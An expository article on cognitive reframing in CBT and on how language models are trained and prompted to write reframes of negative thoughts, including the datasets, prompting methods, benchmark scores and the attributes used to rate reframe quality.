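# Cognitive reframing of negative thoughts by language models, and how the quality of a reframe is judged

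## What cognitive reframing is and when a reframe is accurate

Cognitive reframing, also called cognitive restructuring, is a psychotherapy technique in which a person examines a negative thought and replaces it with a more balanced one. It is the core technique of cognitive therapy and a standard part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a family of structured talking treatments for depression, anxiety and many other problems. People also practise it alone, with worksheets and apps. Researchers have built language models into some of these tools. A person types in a thought, such as "I'm bad at my job", with an account of what happened, and the model writes another way to see it, called a reframe.

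Most reframes contain a claim about a person's life, and the claim can be false. Therapists had a procedure for dealing with this long before language models existed.

### Beck's model and the thought record

The procedure goes back to Aaron Beck, a psychiatrist trained in psychoanalysis. He set out to confirm the psychoanalytic theory that depressed people turn unconscious rage against themselves. In *How an anomalous finding led to a new system of psychotherapy*, Beck (2006) recalls looking for this hostility in his depressed patients' dreams and finding less of it than in the dreams of people without depression. In the patients' dreams, other people rejected, deserted or thwarted them, and the patients described their waking lives in much the same way. Beck came to think that this bleak view of themselves was the basic process in depression and that there was no need to look for a deeper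 cause.

Beck also noticed that a very quick thought, which the patient was barely aware of, often came just before the sadness. He called these automatic thoughts. In his model, an event sets off an automatic thought, and the thought sets off the emotion. The idea that interpretations disturb people more than events do is much older. *The Therapeutic Relationship in Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy* (Kazantzis, Dattilio and Dobson, 2017) traces it to the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, and adds that the idea doesn't make trauma or extreme stress any less real.

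Beck added a treatment. When he guided patients to examine how valid their automatic thoughts were, they began to interpret their experiences more realistically, and their sadness eased. In a first randomized trial, cognitive therapy did better than the antidepressant imipramine at the end of treatment and a year later. In the later comparisons Beck cites, the difference between therapy and drugs was smaller. All of these trials tested a whole course of therapy, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the new thoughts being true.

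*Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* divides restructuring into four steps. The client identifies the automatic thought, works out how it is distorted, challenges the distortions (for example, by listing evidence for and against the interpretation) and then rebuts the thought. The second step rests on the assumption that the thought is distorted, which is reasonable in a depression clinic but less safe elsewhere.

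Patients do much of their reframing on paper. Beck's original form, the Daily Record of Dysfunctional Thoughts, prompted them to write a "rational response" beside each negative thought. According to Psychology Tools' *What To Try When The CBT Thought Records Don't Work*, Christine Padesky and Dennis Greenberger later added two columns, for evidence for and against the thought, creating what clinicians call a thought record.

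*Thought record*, a self-help page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), has seven prompts and a short worked example. In the example, someone is annoyed that they forgot to run an errand. They feel "frustrated, stupid" and think that they never get anything right and that nobody can trust them with simple tasks. As evidence for the thought, they write that they have forgotten things like this before. As evidence against it, they write that they remembered everything else that day and are usually reliable about errands. They then write an alternative thought, that they remember far more errands than they forget, that the forgotten ones just stick in the memory, and that they are trustworthy most of the time. When they describe their feelings again, they are calmer.

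The alternative thought is "balanced" in the sense that it includes evidence on both sides. It admits that this has happened before and adds "but not often". However, every entry comes from the person filling in the form. If they forget errands every week and would rather not remember it, the same seven steps will lead them to a false conclusion, and they will probably still feel calmer. The worksheet's only safeguard against this is the NHS instruction to be as honest as possible.

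### Thinking traps, reappraisal and positive thinking

To help people find the weak point in a thought, CBT has a vocabulary of common errors. Clinicians call them cognitive distortions, and self-help tools tend to say thinking traps. Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction*, who built a reframing tool for a mental health website, list several:

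- Mind reading is assuming that you know what others think.
- All-or-nothing thinking is seeing only extremes.
- Overgeneralizing is jumping to a broad conclusion from one experience.
- Catastrophizing is going straight to the worst case.

In one worked example, a PhD student who has struggled with a research project thinks "I'll never complete my PhD". The thought may involve catastrophizing and fortune telling (trying to predict the future). In the suggested reframe, the student admits to imagining the worst and says that this project failed but yielded meaningful hypotheses for the next one.

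A trap label identifies a pattern of thinking but doesn't establish whether the thought is true. Some students who think they will never finish do not finish. The reframe also adds a factual claim, that the failed project produced good hypotheses. The example's description of the situation doesn't mention this, so someone reading only that description can't tell whether it is true, though the student would know.

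Psychologists who study emotion use a related term, cognitive reappraisal. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, define it as reframing the meaning of a situation to change its emotional impact, for instance by treating a professional setback as a chance to grow. The two techniques overlap in practice, and their chatbot combines them. Its first seven questions follow the early part of a thought record, covering the situation, thoughts, feelings and behaviour in that order. The eighth is whether the trigger justifies the intensity of the reaction. In the ninth, the user tries to see the trigger as a challenge instead of a threat, and in the tenth, as an opportunity.

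A reappraisal succeeds if the person feels differently, while restructuring also has to hold up against the evidence. *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes restructuring as identifying a distressing thought, examining the assumptions and evidence under it, and developing a more balanced interpretation. In the chatbot's sequence, only the eighth question comes close to testing the thought against evidence. Someone could answer the ninth and tenth sincerely, feel better, and still not know whether what they feared was true.

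Positive thinking replaces a negative thought with a pleasant one without testing it against the evidence. Even good self-help material can slip into this. The NHS's *Reframing unhelpful thoughts* gives the example of someone who is sure that a task at work will go wrong and that everyone will think they are a failure. It tells readers to first check how likely that outcome is and whether there is good evidence for it, then offers two sample reframes. In the first, the person says that they have prepared, have put in a lot of work and will do their best, all of which they can check. The second starts from the many tasks they have completed before and ends "so no one will think I'm a failure". Past success does not establish what colleagues will privately think, so this reframe is still mind reading, even though the prediction is now positive.

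### Testing a thought together

In principle, a practice called collaborative empiricism keeps CBT from becoming positive thinking. The therapist and client treat the thought as a hypothesis and look for evidence on it together. Kazantzis and colleagues consider the hallmarks of the therapeutic relationship in CBT to be the client's active part in this work and the use of the scientific method on the client's own experience.

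In the Beck Institute's *Why CBT Therapists Don't Challenge Clients' Cognitions and Why It Matters* (2024), Judith Beck, the psychologist who heads this CBT training centre, explains the reasons. Therapists often do not know in advance how distorted a thought is. Thoughts such as "I'm going to run out of money" or "My partner is cheating on me" "may be 100% true". Even when a therapist is fairly sure a thought is false, saying so rarely changes the client's mind and can damage their trust.

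Her example is a client she calls Brenda, who heard from nobody over a weekend and concluded "No one cares about me". The therapist suggests finding out whether the thought is 100% true, 0% true or somewhere in between. She grants that Brenda's daughter may not care, but asks if there could be another reason she didn't call. Brenda remembers that her daughter has a big project due, but isn't sure which explanation is right. The therapist then recalls from earlier sessions that the daughter usually visits on Sundays and organised a big birthday party last month. Brenda had also rung two friends, but one was away and the other was busy with family. By the end, Brenda thinks the thought is "really not true" and that loneliness had coloured it.

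Much of the evidence came from the therapist, who had notes and remembered past weeks. Brenda at first said only that her phone had been silent, which fit "she was busy" and "she doesn't care" about equally well.

Padesky, whose thought record columns appeared above, has long taught therapists to listen for such gaps. In a 1993 talk, which she revisits in *Action, Dialogue & Discovery* (2019), she argued that therapists should use questions to guide discovery, not to change minds. Her method has four stages: questions that gather information, empathic listening, summaries, and questions that ask the client to compare this information with the original belief. While listening, the therapist also notices what the client leaves out. A client who says "I looked so weird at the party" has described a feeling but not how anyone else reacted, so the therapist asks what other people said. Padesky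 might now also act out the conversation with the client on video, so they can both check how weird the client looked.

The evidence for this style of questioning is weaker than its reputation suggests. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023) reviewed the few available studies and found that it reduced depression from one session to the next, particularly in pessimistic patients, but found no research on how patients were doing at the end of therapy. Padesky mentions an experiment in which lay observers watched a ten-minute video of a therapist who either explained things to a client with panic disorder or drew out the same information by asking questions. The observers preferred the session with questions and thought it was more helpful, but the experiment didn't measure whether questioning helped patients recover.

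### Accurate, helpful, liked

The discussion so far has involved three properties of a reframe, which need separate names. They are cruder than the seven attributes that researchers later defined for rating reframes, but most disputes about those ratings are about these three properties.

A reframe is accurate if it fits the facts of the situation, including facts the person did not mention. It is helpful if it improves the person's mood or later behavior, and it matters whether this is measured after five minutes or five months. It is liked if the person approves of it when they read it, and a thumbs-up button records this approval.

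A reframe's accuracy, helpfulness and appeal often go together, but Judith Beck's two examples of true thoughts show how they can differ. Suppose the bank balance confirms that the client will run out of money. "I can cover the rent until March, so I should talk to my landlord now" is accurate and probably helpful, but few people would enjoy reading it. Or suppose the client's partner is having an affair. "He's distant because work is hard on him, and we're fine" might please the client immediately and help them sleep that night, but it is false and will do harm within months.

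Philosophers of psychiatry disagree about whether a false thought can help in the long run, using the words validity and utility for what is here called accuracy and helpfulness. Ratnayake holds that CBT does not make people's views of themselves more accurate and instead encourages a positive reading that protects them from anxiety and depression. Bamboulis and Bortolotti (2022) reply in *The epistemic relevance of cognitive behavioural therapy*. They consider a student, Susie, who gets a mediocre mark on one test and concludes that she will fail the course. They accept that she could turn out to be right, but deny that this would make her thought a good one, since she jumped to it without weighing her evidence. If therapy gets her to ask whether the test was unusually hard, or whether she was tired, her next prediction will be based on evidence, whether or not it proves right.

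This seems right about Susie, but the gain they describe comes from her doing the weighing herself. If someone else writes the reframe, she gets the conclusion without doing that weighing, so it matters more whether the conclusion is true.

They also accept that some illusions are useful. People who overrate their talents give up less easily and so reach more of their goals. If Susie is sure she will pass a test, she may study harder and pass. But a belief can only help make itself true if it is about the future, and nothing Susie believes can change how hard last week's test was.

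A therapist or a model also cannot assume that the gloomier thought is the less accurate one. *Depressive realism*, a meta-analysis of studies comparing the judgements of depressed and non-depressed people, found that both groups leaned towards the positive, and that non-depressed people did so more (an effect size of 0.29 against 0.14, both small). This gives only weak support to the idea that depressed people are "sadder but wiser", and that support nearly vanished in the studies that compared judgements with an objective standard. *Costs and benefits of realism and optimism* (2015) also rejects as too simple the view that people must distort the truth to feel well.

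Sometimes more than one reading of a situation is accurate. If Brenda's daughter spent the weekend on her project, "she was busy" and "she put her work first" are both true, though they will feel very different to Brenda. Whether a setback is an opportunity depends partly on what the person does next, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as "bad" or a "failure". But the facts still rule some readings out. If the daughter was at home all weekend and had decided not to ring, the kinder reading, "she was busy", is wrong.

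### An example to keep in view

In an invented example, a user of a reframing tool writes "My manager moved me off the project I was leading" and gives the negative thought as "I'm bad at my job". The user doesn't mention three missed deadlines and a warning, so neither the model nor anyone who rates its answer has this information. Here are two possible reframes.

Reframe A: "Being moved off one project doesn't show I'm bad at my job. I don't know why it happened, so I'll ask her what to change."

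Reframe B: "It hurts after all the work I put in. This was a staffing decision, not a judgement of me, so I'll put my energy into the next project."

Given the facts that the user left out, B is false.

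## How language models generate reframes

A language model could write either of the two reframes above, depending on its training and prompt. Early systems treated reframing as rewriting a negative sentence to make it more positive. Later systems prompt a large general-purpose model with expert examples, written principles or a series of questions to work through before writing the reframe. These newer methods give the model much more guidance on how to reframe, but hardly any more information about the person.

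### Rewriting without contradicting the source

Positive reframing developed from sentiment transfer, in which a program turns a negative sentence into a positive one. Often the program only has to swap one word, as when "this was a bland dish" becomes "this was a tasty dish", but the new sentence contradicts what the diner meant. In *Inducing Positive Perspectives with Text Reframing*, Ziems, Li and colleagues (2022) set the harder task of offering a more positive view without contradicting the original. For the bland dish they suggest "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one", which still implies that the dish was disappointing. They rule out contradiction because research they cite suggests that faked positivity may do more harm than good.

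They took six strategies from positive psychology, the study of wellbeing and personal strengths:

- Growth mindset treats a difficulty as a chance to improve. "I'm such a lazy procrastinator" becomes "I'm determined to learn better time management".
- Impermanence points out that bad experiences pass and that other people have them too. After a failed test, the reframe is that "everyone slips up now and then".
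- Neutralizing replaces a harsh word with a milder one, so terrible customer service "could use some improvement".
- Optimism moves the emphasis to the good parts of a situation without denying the bad ones. Someone worn out by the week thinks about the weekend.
- Self-affirmation brings up the writer's own strengths or values, such as courage or patience.
- Thankfulness adds gratitude, for instance for having a job worth getting out of bed for.

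None of the six strategies requires weighing evidence for and against a thought. Neutralizing, as defined here, can soften the wording and leave the belief unchanged.

The team collected more than a million tweets with the hashtag #stressed, posted between 2012 and 2021. They removed replies, links, very short posts and anything that a sentiment program didn't score as negative. Then 204 crowdworkers, who had passed a test on recognising the strategies, rewrote a random sample, with two workers on each tweet. The workers chose which strategies to use and recorded their choices. After cleaning, the dataset had 8,349 pairs of a tweet and a reframe. Almost half of the reframes used optimism and over a third used neutralizing, while only a tenth used self-affirmation. Another group of annotators rated 100 of the pairs for genuineness. They didn't know the people who had tweeted years earlier,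 so they had to guess how likely someone in that situation would be to say the reframe. Their average rating was about 4 out of 5.

To train a model, Ziems and colleagues joined each pair into one string. It starts with the tweet, followed by a marker and six yes-or-no tokens for the strategies that the crowdworker used, then a second marker and the reframe. (A token is a word or part of a word.) If the string g has N tokens, training adjusts the model to maximize the average over all N of

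log p(gᵢ | g₀, …, gᵢ₋₁)

The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The formula has no term that measures truth or contradiction. If the model learns not to contradict the tweet, it learns this from the crowdworkers' examples.

The researchers then generated reframes in three settings. Write s for the tweet, t for the reframe and ψ for the strategies:

- In the unconstrained setting, p(t | s), the model gets only the tweet.
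- In the controlled setting, p(t | s, ψ), it also gets the strategies to use.
- In the prediction setting, p(t, ψ | s), it gets the tweet and produces both a reframe and a list of the strategies in it.

They trained several models this way, including BART and T5, which are designed to turn one text into another. They also tested GPT-3, a much larger model, without further training, by putting five example pairs in its prompt. Three raters scored a sample of 50 items from 1 to 5 on how positive the reframe was, how fluently it read and how well it kept the tweet's meaning.

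| Source of the reframe | Meaning | Positivity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, tweet only | 4.13 | 3.81 | 4.15 |
| BART, tweet and strategies | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.27 |
| GPT-3, five examples in the prompt | 3.73 | 4.17 | 4.27 |
| Crowdworkers | 3.80 | 3.82 | 4.18 |

When BART received only the tweet, its reframes stayed closer to the original than GPT-3's, but GPT-3's were more positive. There seems to be a trade-off between the two qualities, though not a strict one, because BART improved on both when it also received the reframing strategies that a crowdworker had picked for the same tweet. That version of BART therefore had some human help.

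BART surprisingly beat the crowdworkers at keeping the original meaning, probably in part because it sometimes copied the original text. Given a tweet about wanting to throw a tantrum, BART repeated the whole tweet and added "But I'm strong, and I know I can handle it". In a manual review of 100 outputs from the best BART model, 26% made only insubstantial changes. Another 9% contradicted the tweet, 6% contradicted themselves, and 2% contained something made up, such as a good night's sleep in reply to a post about nosebleeds in the bath.

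One of the contradictions shows a problem with the task itself. A student tweeted "Feel like crying, this math class is impossible to pass", and BART wrote that the class is hard "but I know I can pass it". This is an error under the rule against contradicting the original text. But a therapist would want to test a thought like "impossible to pass", and a replacement for it will have to contradict it. A tweet mixes the situation with the writer's thought about it, and the rule applies to both, whereas cognitive reframing needs to keep the facts fixed and let the thought change.

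The rule also allows claims that go beyond the source. Someone tweeted that $1,000 would change their life because they were stressed about rent, bills and food. BART's reframe was "I need to learn how to manage my money better", and the crowdworker's also proposed making a budget. Neither contradicts the tweet, but nothing in the tweet suggests that the person budgets badly, and they may just earn too little.

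### Thoughts written for invented people

Maddela, Ung and colleagues (2023), in *Training Models to Generate, Recognize, and Reframe Unhelpful Thoughts*, brought the task closer to CBT. They wanted to produce practice material for people learning to reframe, and they built their dataset, PATTERNREFRAME, around ten thinking traps from a widely used self-help book. They collected it in four steps:

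1. A crowdworker received one of the traps and a persona, which is a few made-up sentences about a person, such as "I teach a yoga class. I am single." The worker wrote a thought that fit both.
2. Five workers marked which traps they saw in the thought. The team dropped any thought that most of them found irrelevant or nonsensical.
3. Workers wrote three new versions of each thought that fit the same context but no longer contained the trap. They could use five suggested strategies, much like those above, or their own.
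4. Five workers judged whether each new version removed the trap without logically contradicting the original. The team kept the versions that a majority accepted.

This produced 9,688 thoughts and 26,507 reframes. The judges often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.355 on which traps a thought contained and 0.454 on whether a reframe was valid.

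Some of the accepted reframes have the same fault as the second NHS example, which replaced a gloomy guess about other people's thoughts with a cheerful one. In one example, the narrator auditioned for a surf team, the coach avoided them, and they are sure the coach dislikes their skills. The reframe is "I'm sure the coach always tries to appear neutral during try-outs". In another, an aunt whose nephews didn't want to visit decides that "they must be busy". Both reframes are still mind reading, and the natural repair for that is to admit that you don't know. Yet the annotators classed as many reframes of mind-reading thoughts under optimism as under neutralizing (29.6% each), even though Maddela and colleagues had redefined neutralizing to mean replacing an unrealistic thought with a realistic one.

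The audition was also invented, so there are no facts about the coach to check a reframe against. Paid writers produced all the thoughts by imagining someone else's life, a limitation the team acknowledges. A CBT-trained psychologist spot-checked the data and found it generally sound, but this can only mean that the reframes are plausible. A model trained on these pairs of thoughts and reframes can learn that a charitable guess counts as a good reframe.

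The team fine-tuned three existing models, training them further on part of the dataset, and compared them with GPT-3.5, which got a single example in its prompt. The fine-tuned models scored about 70 on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases an output shares with a human-written reference, while GPT-3.5 scored 51.5. But when nine people rated each of 100 reframes from every model, GPT-3.5 came first at removing the trap. All the models did this in over 70% of cases.

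Copying again helps explain the gap. Given a thought in which someone called last week's date "a total fail" and concluded "I'm going to be single forever", the fine-tuned model R2C2 returned it unchanged. An output like that is fluent, keeps the meaning and shares many words with any reference that repeats the part about the date, but it doesn't reframe anything. For the same thought, GPT-3.5 wrote that the date "wasn't a great match, but I'm open to meeting someone new".

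### Borrowing from expert examples

The next method had clinicians rather than crowdworkers write the reframes, and kept the situation separate from the thought. In *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction*, Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) assembled 300 pairs of a situation and a negative thought. Of these, 180 came from an existing set of thought records by crowdworkers, and 120 came from visitors to the website of Mental Health America, a US non-profit, who described their own struggles. Fifteen mental health practitioners and clinical psychology graduate students then wrote two reframes for each pair, or 600 reframes, and noted which was more positive, more actionable and so on.

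A dataset of 600 is small for fine-tuning, so the team put examples into the prompt of GPT-3 (a 2022 version). A fixed set of examples often failed on problems unlike any in the set, such as the racing thoughts of someone with anxiety. They therefore chose new examples for every user:

1. A program converts the user's situation S and thought T into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
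2. For every stored example, with situation s and thought t, it computes cos(s, S) × cos(t, T). The cosine is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction.
3. It takes the five examples with the highest scores and puts them into the prompt, together with the reframes that the experts wrote for them.
4. GPT-3 reads the five examples, then the user's situation and thought, and writes a reframe in the same manner.

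The score multiplies the two similarities, so an example has to match reasonably well on both to rank high. If the situations match at 0.9 and the thoughts at 0.5, the score is 0.45. An example with 0.7 for each gets 0.49 and ranks higher. The team tried 1, 5, 10 and 20 examples on 100 situations they had written, and judged that 5 gave the best reframes.

Three practitioners rated the results and those of other methods on five-point scales for helpfulness and relatability (how much a person could identify with the reframe).

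| Method | Relatability | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, five most similar examples | 3.10 | 4.11 |
| GPT-3, five random examples | 2.97 | 3.98 |
| BART trained on #stressed tweets | 2.67 | 2.40 |

Choosing similar examples added only 0.13 points on each scale. Most of the improvement over BART appeared even with random examples, so it came from the larger model and the clinicians' reframes. BART's low helpfulness score suggests that making a thought more positive does little by itself to help people, though BART had also been trained on tweets and was tested on a different kind of text.

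Sharma and colleagues also used the experts' comparisons to increase or decrease single attributes of a reframe. To make a reframe more actionable, they gave GPT-3 five pairs of expert reframes, each with the less actionable one first. The new reframe then started a sixth pair, which GPT-3 completed. Reversing the order within the pairs makes a reframe less actionable. A less actionable version of Reframe A, for instance, might lose the plan to ask the manager what to change. The prompt needs only examples of the change, not a definition of the attribute. For thinking traps, GPT-3 instead writes two reframes, one from examples that address the trap in the original thought and one from examples that don't.

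This made controlled experiments possible, because the researchers could offer people several versions of the same reframe. But the versions probably differ in more than one way, because two reframes by the same clinician seldom differ only in actionability, and the model imitates all the differences between them.

### Principles for changing an appraisal

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided*, gave the model written principles instead of examples. The principles were based on the theory that emotions come from how people appraise a situation. After a breakup, someone who thinks it was their own fault may feel guilty, while someone who thinks their partner treated them unfairly may feel angry. They need different reappraisals because their emotions come from different beliefs.

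Psychologists have identified 47 dimensions along which people appraise situations. The RESORT framework uses six that cover many everyday problems. For each dimension, expert psychologists wrote a "constitution", a short set of principles that goes into the model's prompt.

| Dimension | The person's question | What the constitution asks the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-responsibility | Did I cause this? | Ease excessive blame. If the person did something wrong and feels no responsibility, kindly but objectively encourage them to consider their part. |
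| Problem-focused coping | Can I deal with the consequences? | Find the parts they can control, break them into steps, and suggest asking friends or family for support if it is too much. |
| Attentional activity | Does this need more of my attention? | Have them check whether it is worth their attention and, if not, turn to something more important or less stressful. |
| Emotion-focused coping | Can I cope with this emotionally? | Help them recognise what upsets them, reduce the negative emotion and avoid its triggers. |
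| Self-controllable | Can I control what is happening? | Judge this from the outside, then guide them to act, seek help or take a break. |
| Consistency with internal values | Does this fit my values? | Acknowledge their values, but have them consider other people's views and possible misunderstandings. |

Unlike the methods described so far, the first constitution includes an instruction to tell someone that they might be at fault. But the model has to use the person's own post to decide whether they are.

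The team tried two prompting schemes. Write M for the model, P for the post, Cₖ for the k-th constitution and ⊕ for joining texts together. In individual guided reappraisal, the model writes a separate response for each dimension:

rₖ = M(P ⊕ *reappraise* ⊕ Cₖ)

Here *reappraise* is a general request to help the writer see the situation differently. In iterative guided refinement, the model writes one response and revises it five times:

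r₁ = M(P ⊕ *reappraise* ⊕ C₁)

rₖ = M(P ⊕ rₖ₋₁ ⊕ Cₖ ⊕ *revise*), for k = 2, …, 6

The model restarts before every revision, with only the post, its latest draft and the next constitution as input. The final response, r₆, should cover all six dimensions. An invented detail in the first draft may persist, because that draft is used to write the second and no step checks for claims that the post doesn't support.

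Zhan and colleagues also tested an extra step in which the model first identifies the person's appraisal:

aₖ = M(P ⊕ *appraise*ₖ)

The model gives a rating and a reason, for example that the writer feels largely responsible because they keep apologising. It then writes or revises a response in light of aₖ, and revises it again to follow the constitution. The iterative scheme makes three calls to the model for each dimension, or 18 in total, compared with six without the extra step.

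The study tested GPT-4 Turbo and two small open models, Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), on 400 Reddit posts from forums on anxiety, anger, parenting and Covid-19. The posts averaged about 160 tokens, much longer than a tweet, which gave the models more context. Clinical psychologists who rated a sample found that the constitutions brought all three models' responses closer to the intended reappraisals.

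### Reasoning before the reframe

Researchers have tried to make models work toward a new thought in several steps, as a therapist does with a client. Xiao and colleagues built one such system, HealMe, in 2024. In *Does "Reasoning" with Large Language Models Improve Recognizing, Generating and Reframing Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Qi, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe three stages in HealMe's prompts. The model first separates the circumstances from the feelings about them, then brainstorms other perspectives, and finally develops an empathetic new thought that the person can act on.

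The first stage separates fact from interpretation, which were mixed in the tweets. In the manager example, the circumstance is that she moved the user off a project, and "I'm bad at my job" is an interpretation. Brainstorming might then suggest a staffing problem, poor performance or a change of plans as explanations. The last stage must still produce a thought, which can leave the explanation open, as Reframe A does, or settle on the kindest one, as Reframe B does.

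SocraticReframe, the method in Goel, Daheim and colleagues (2025), *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting*, has the model write out a dialogue first. An ordinary reframing model produces a reframe r directly from a thought t and whatever background c is available, one token at a time:

p(r | t, c) = ∏ₙ p(rₙ | t, c, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

SocraticReframe adds a series of questions and answers, s, which the model has to write before the reframe:

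p(s, r | t, c) = p(s | t, c) × p(r | t, c, s)

The six types of question cover clarification, assumptions, reasons and evidence, implications, other viewpoints, and the question itself. Basing the reframe on such an exchange is meant to improve it and to let readers see how the model reached it.

No existing dataset contained these dialogues, so Goel and colleagues had GPT-4 write them. They gave it the negative thought, the background, the finished reframe and sample dialogues from the clinical literature, and it wrote a conversation leading from the thought to the reframe. They then fine-tuned two smaller models, Llama and Mistral, to produce the dialogue and then the reframe.

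In this dialogue, the model answers its own questions. One example starts from the situation "I don't have a job" and the thought "I am a failure". Asked what this means, the imaginary person replies that they can't get a job "no matter how hard I try", though the situation doesn't mention any job applications. In another example, the person is asked whether this has happened before and answers that there was "a similar situation last year". A therapist asks that question because the client's answer may change the conclusion. Here the answer is invented, and in the training data GPT-4 wrote it after the conclusion was already fixed. Padesky warned therapists against using questions to lead clients to a conclusion chosen in advance, which is what these dialogues do.

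Models trained on the Socratic dialogues scored higher than the same models trained without them on every automatic measure, across three datasets: the #stressed tweets, PATTERNREFRAME and the clinicians' reframes. The gains were small. On the clinicians' reframes, for example, Mistral's BLEU score rose from 30.0 to 31.7. The researchers report that human raters saw an improvement too. Asking a model to write a Socratic dialogue, without training it on any, didn't work as well. In all nine comparisons, it led to lower scores for closeness in meaning to the human reframes (BLEURT) than a plain request to think step by step. So the fine-tuned models' gains seem to have come from GPT-4's examples and not from the question-and-answer format alone.

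Does reasoning in general help? Qi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 thoughts from PATTERNREFRAME. They compared ordinary models with models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and with GPT-3.5 under four reasoning methods:

- Chain of thought asks the model to think step by step.
- Tree of thoughts has it explore and evaluate several branching lines of reasoning.
- Diagnosis of thought has it separate facts from subjective thoughts, reason for and against the thought, and summarize the beliefs underneath.
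- Self-consistency samples several lines of reasoning and keeps the most consistent answer.

They compared each reframe with the crowdworkers' reframes, scoring the overlap in wording (ROUGE) and the similarity of embeddings. A perfect match would score 1 on both.

| Model and method | ROUGE | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, self-consistency | 0.307 | 0.906 |
| GPT-3.5, no added method | 0.287 | 0.902 |
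| GPT-4o | 0.283 | 0.904 |
| GPT-3.5, diagnosis of thought | 0.267 | 0.898 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.228 | 0.897 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 0.196 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5, tree of thoughts | 0.160 | 0.859 |
| o1 | 0.126 | 0.886 |

The reframing scores don't support the paper's claim that added reasoning methods consistently beat models trained for reasoning. Self-consistency was the only added method that beat plain GPT-3.5, and its margin of 0.02 is small next to a standard deviation of about 0.13. Chain of thought and tree of thoughts made the results clearly worse. Diagnosis of thought slightly lowered the reframing scores, although it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a separate task, naming the thinking trap, from 43% to 96%. Apparently a model can get much better at identifying what is wrong with a thought without getting any better, on these measures, at reframing it.

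These measures can't show that reasoning is useless either. No human rated the reframes, and Maddela and colleagues had already found, with the same dataset, that the model with the lowest overlap received the highest human ratings. Crowdworkers' reframes average about 24 words, so a longer and more careful answer loses points for its length. Self-consistency favours typical answers, which probably resemble what a crowdworker would write. The embedding scores, which depend less on exact wording, are also much closer together. Only raters who know the facts of a situation could judge whether reasoning makes reframes more accurate.

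In a final test, Qi and colleagues told the models which strategy to use, such as optimism. Most scores fell slightly, even though the reference used the same strategy, so the hint should have brought the outputs closer to it, and such hints had helped BART. Controlling how a model reframes may be harder than expected, or the models may have followed the instruction but used different words from the reference.

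### Which early limits have gone

In 2022, Ziems and colleagues concluded that training on thousands of pairs was probably the most reliable way to get good reframes, because prompted models lost too much of the original meaning. A year later, Maddela's raters judged all 100 of the GPT-3.5 reframes they saw to be fluent and consistent with the original thought, though the model had been given only one example. By 2024, the constitutions worked with no examples, even on a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small enough for a clinic or researcher to run privately on their own machines. These studies used different texts and rating scales, so they don't form a single trend, but clumsy wording and the need for large datasets are no longer serious obstacles.

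All the models in these experiments now have successors, so the scores are better evidence about the methods than about what current models can do. Designs have also changed. The 2026 chatbot by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, described in the previous section, asks the user its ten questions. The user experienced the situation, so their answers can include facts that their first message left out. SocraticReframe can't get new facts this way because its model writes both the questions and the answers.

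### What the model has to go on

The methods differ in what they add to the prompt or the training data. With the #stressed tweets, the model learns from other people's rewrites. Retrieval adds five cases from other people's lives, a constitution adds a general rule, and the model writes the Socratic dialogue itself. None of these methods adds new information about the user. The model receives only a tweet, a persona, a Reddit post or a short description of a situation, so anything it writes about the person's life that isn't in that text is a guess.

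A therapist can also be missing facts, but Brenda's therapist had notes from earlier sessions and could ask for more information. To protect privacy, Sharma and colleagues chose not to link a person's visits, so their tool starts each visit with no information from earlier ones. They suggest that learning a person's context over time could be useful if the person consents.

Some of the models' guesses about a person's situation are wrong. In the study by Zhan and colleagues, the psychologists who checked the responses listed assumptions not found in the post among the common factual errors. When Sharma and colleagues gave users a button to flag inappropriate reframes, users flagged 32 of 5,760 suggestions, five of which had made incorrect assumptions about the person's situation. That rate is very low, but it includes only errors that users noticed and chose to report, and someone who wants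 to believe a wrong assumption has little reason to flag it.

Reframe B would pass the rule that a reframe must not contradict its source. The user wrote only that the manager moved them off the project, and "this was a staffing decision" is consistent with that. Giving the model more examples, principles or reasoning steps would not reveal the missed deadlines. The model could still avoid the mistake by leaving the reason open, as Reframe A does, or by asking what the manager said, though asking works only if the user is willing to mention the warning.

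## The rating criteria and how they are computed

Researchers who claim that one reframe is better than another have to say in what respect, and they need a program to score reframes if they want to compare thousands of them. Sharma and colleagues proposed seven attributes of a reframe, and a way to compute each one, in the 2023 study that put clinicians' examples into GPT-3's prompt. Researchers have since used these attributes in other projects.

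The attributes describe the wording of a reframe, and a program can compute them from the text. Sharma and colleagues keep them separate from three outcomes that psychotherapists look for, which only the person using the reframe can report: whether they find it relatable, whether it helps them overcome the negative thought, and whether they remember it when a similar thought comes back.

### The seven attributes

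Sharma and colleagues illustrate the attributes with the example of someone who lost a hackathon (a programming contest) and thinks "I'll never become a successful programmer".

- Addressing thinking traps means dropping the distorted pattern in the thought, here fortune telling. "I don't know what the future will bring" does this. "I will surely become a successful programmer" is still fortune telling, only more cheerful.
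- Rationality means that good reasons support the reframe. "Just losing one hackathon doesn't define my failure" reflects the evidence that one contest says little about a career.
- Positivity is how far the reframe stresses the bright side. "I'm going to win every hackathon from now on" has too much of it and sets the person up for disappointment, while "I may or may not succeed, but I'll keep trying" is balanced.
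- Empathy means acknowledging the feeling, as in "It is okay to feel disappointed for not winning the hackathon".
- Actionability is highest when the reframe names something to do, such as practising and entering more hackathons. "I can keep trying" is vaguer, and "I may or may not become a successful programmer" offers nothing to act on.
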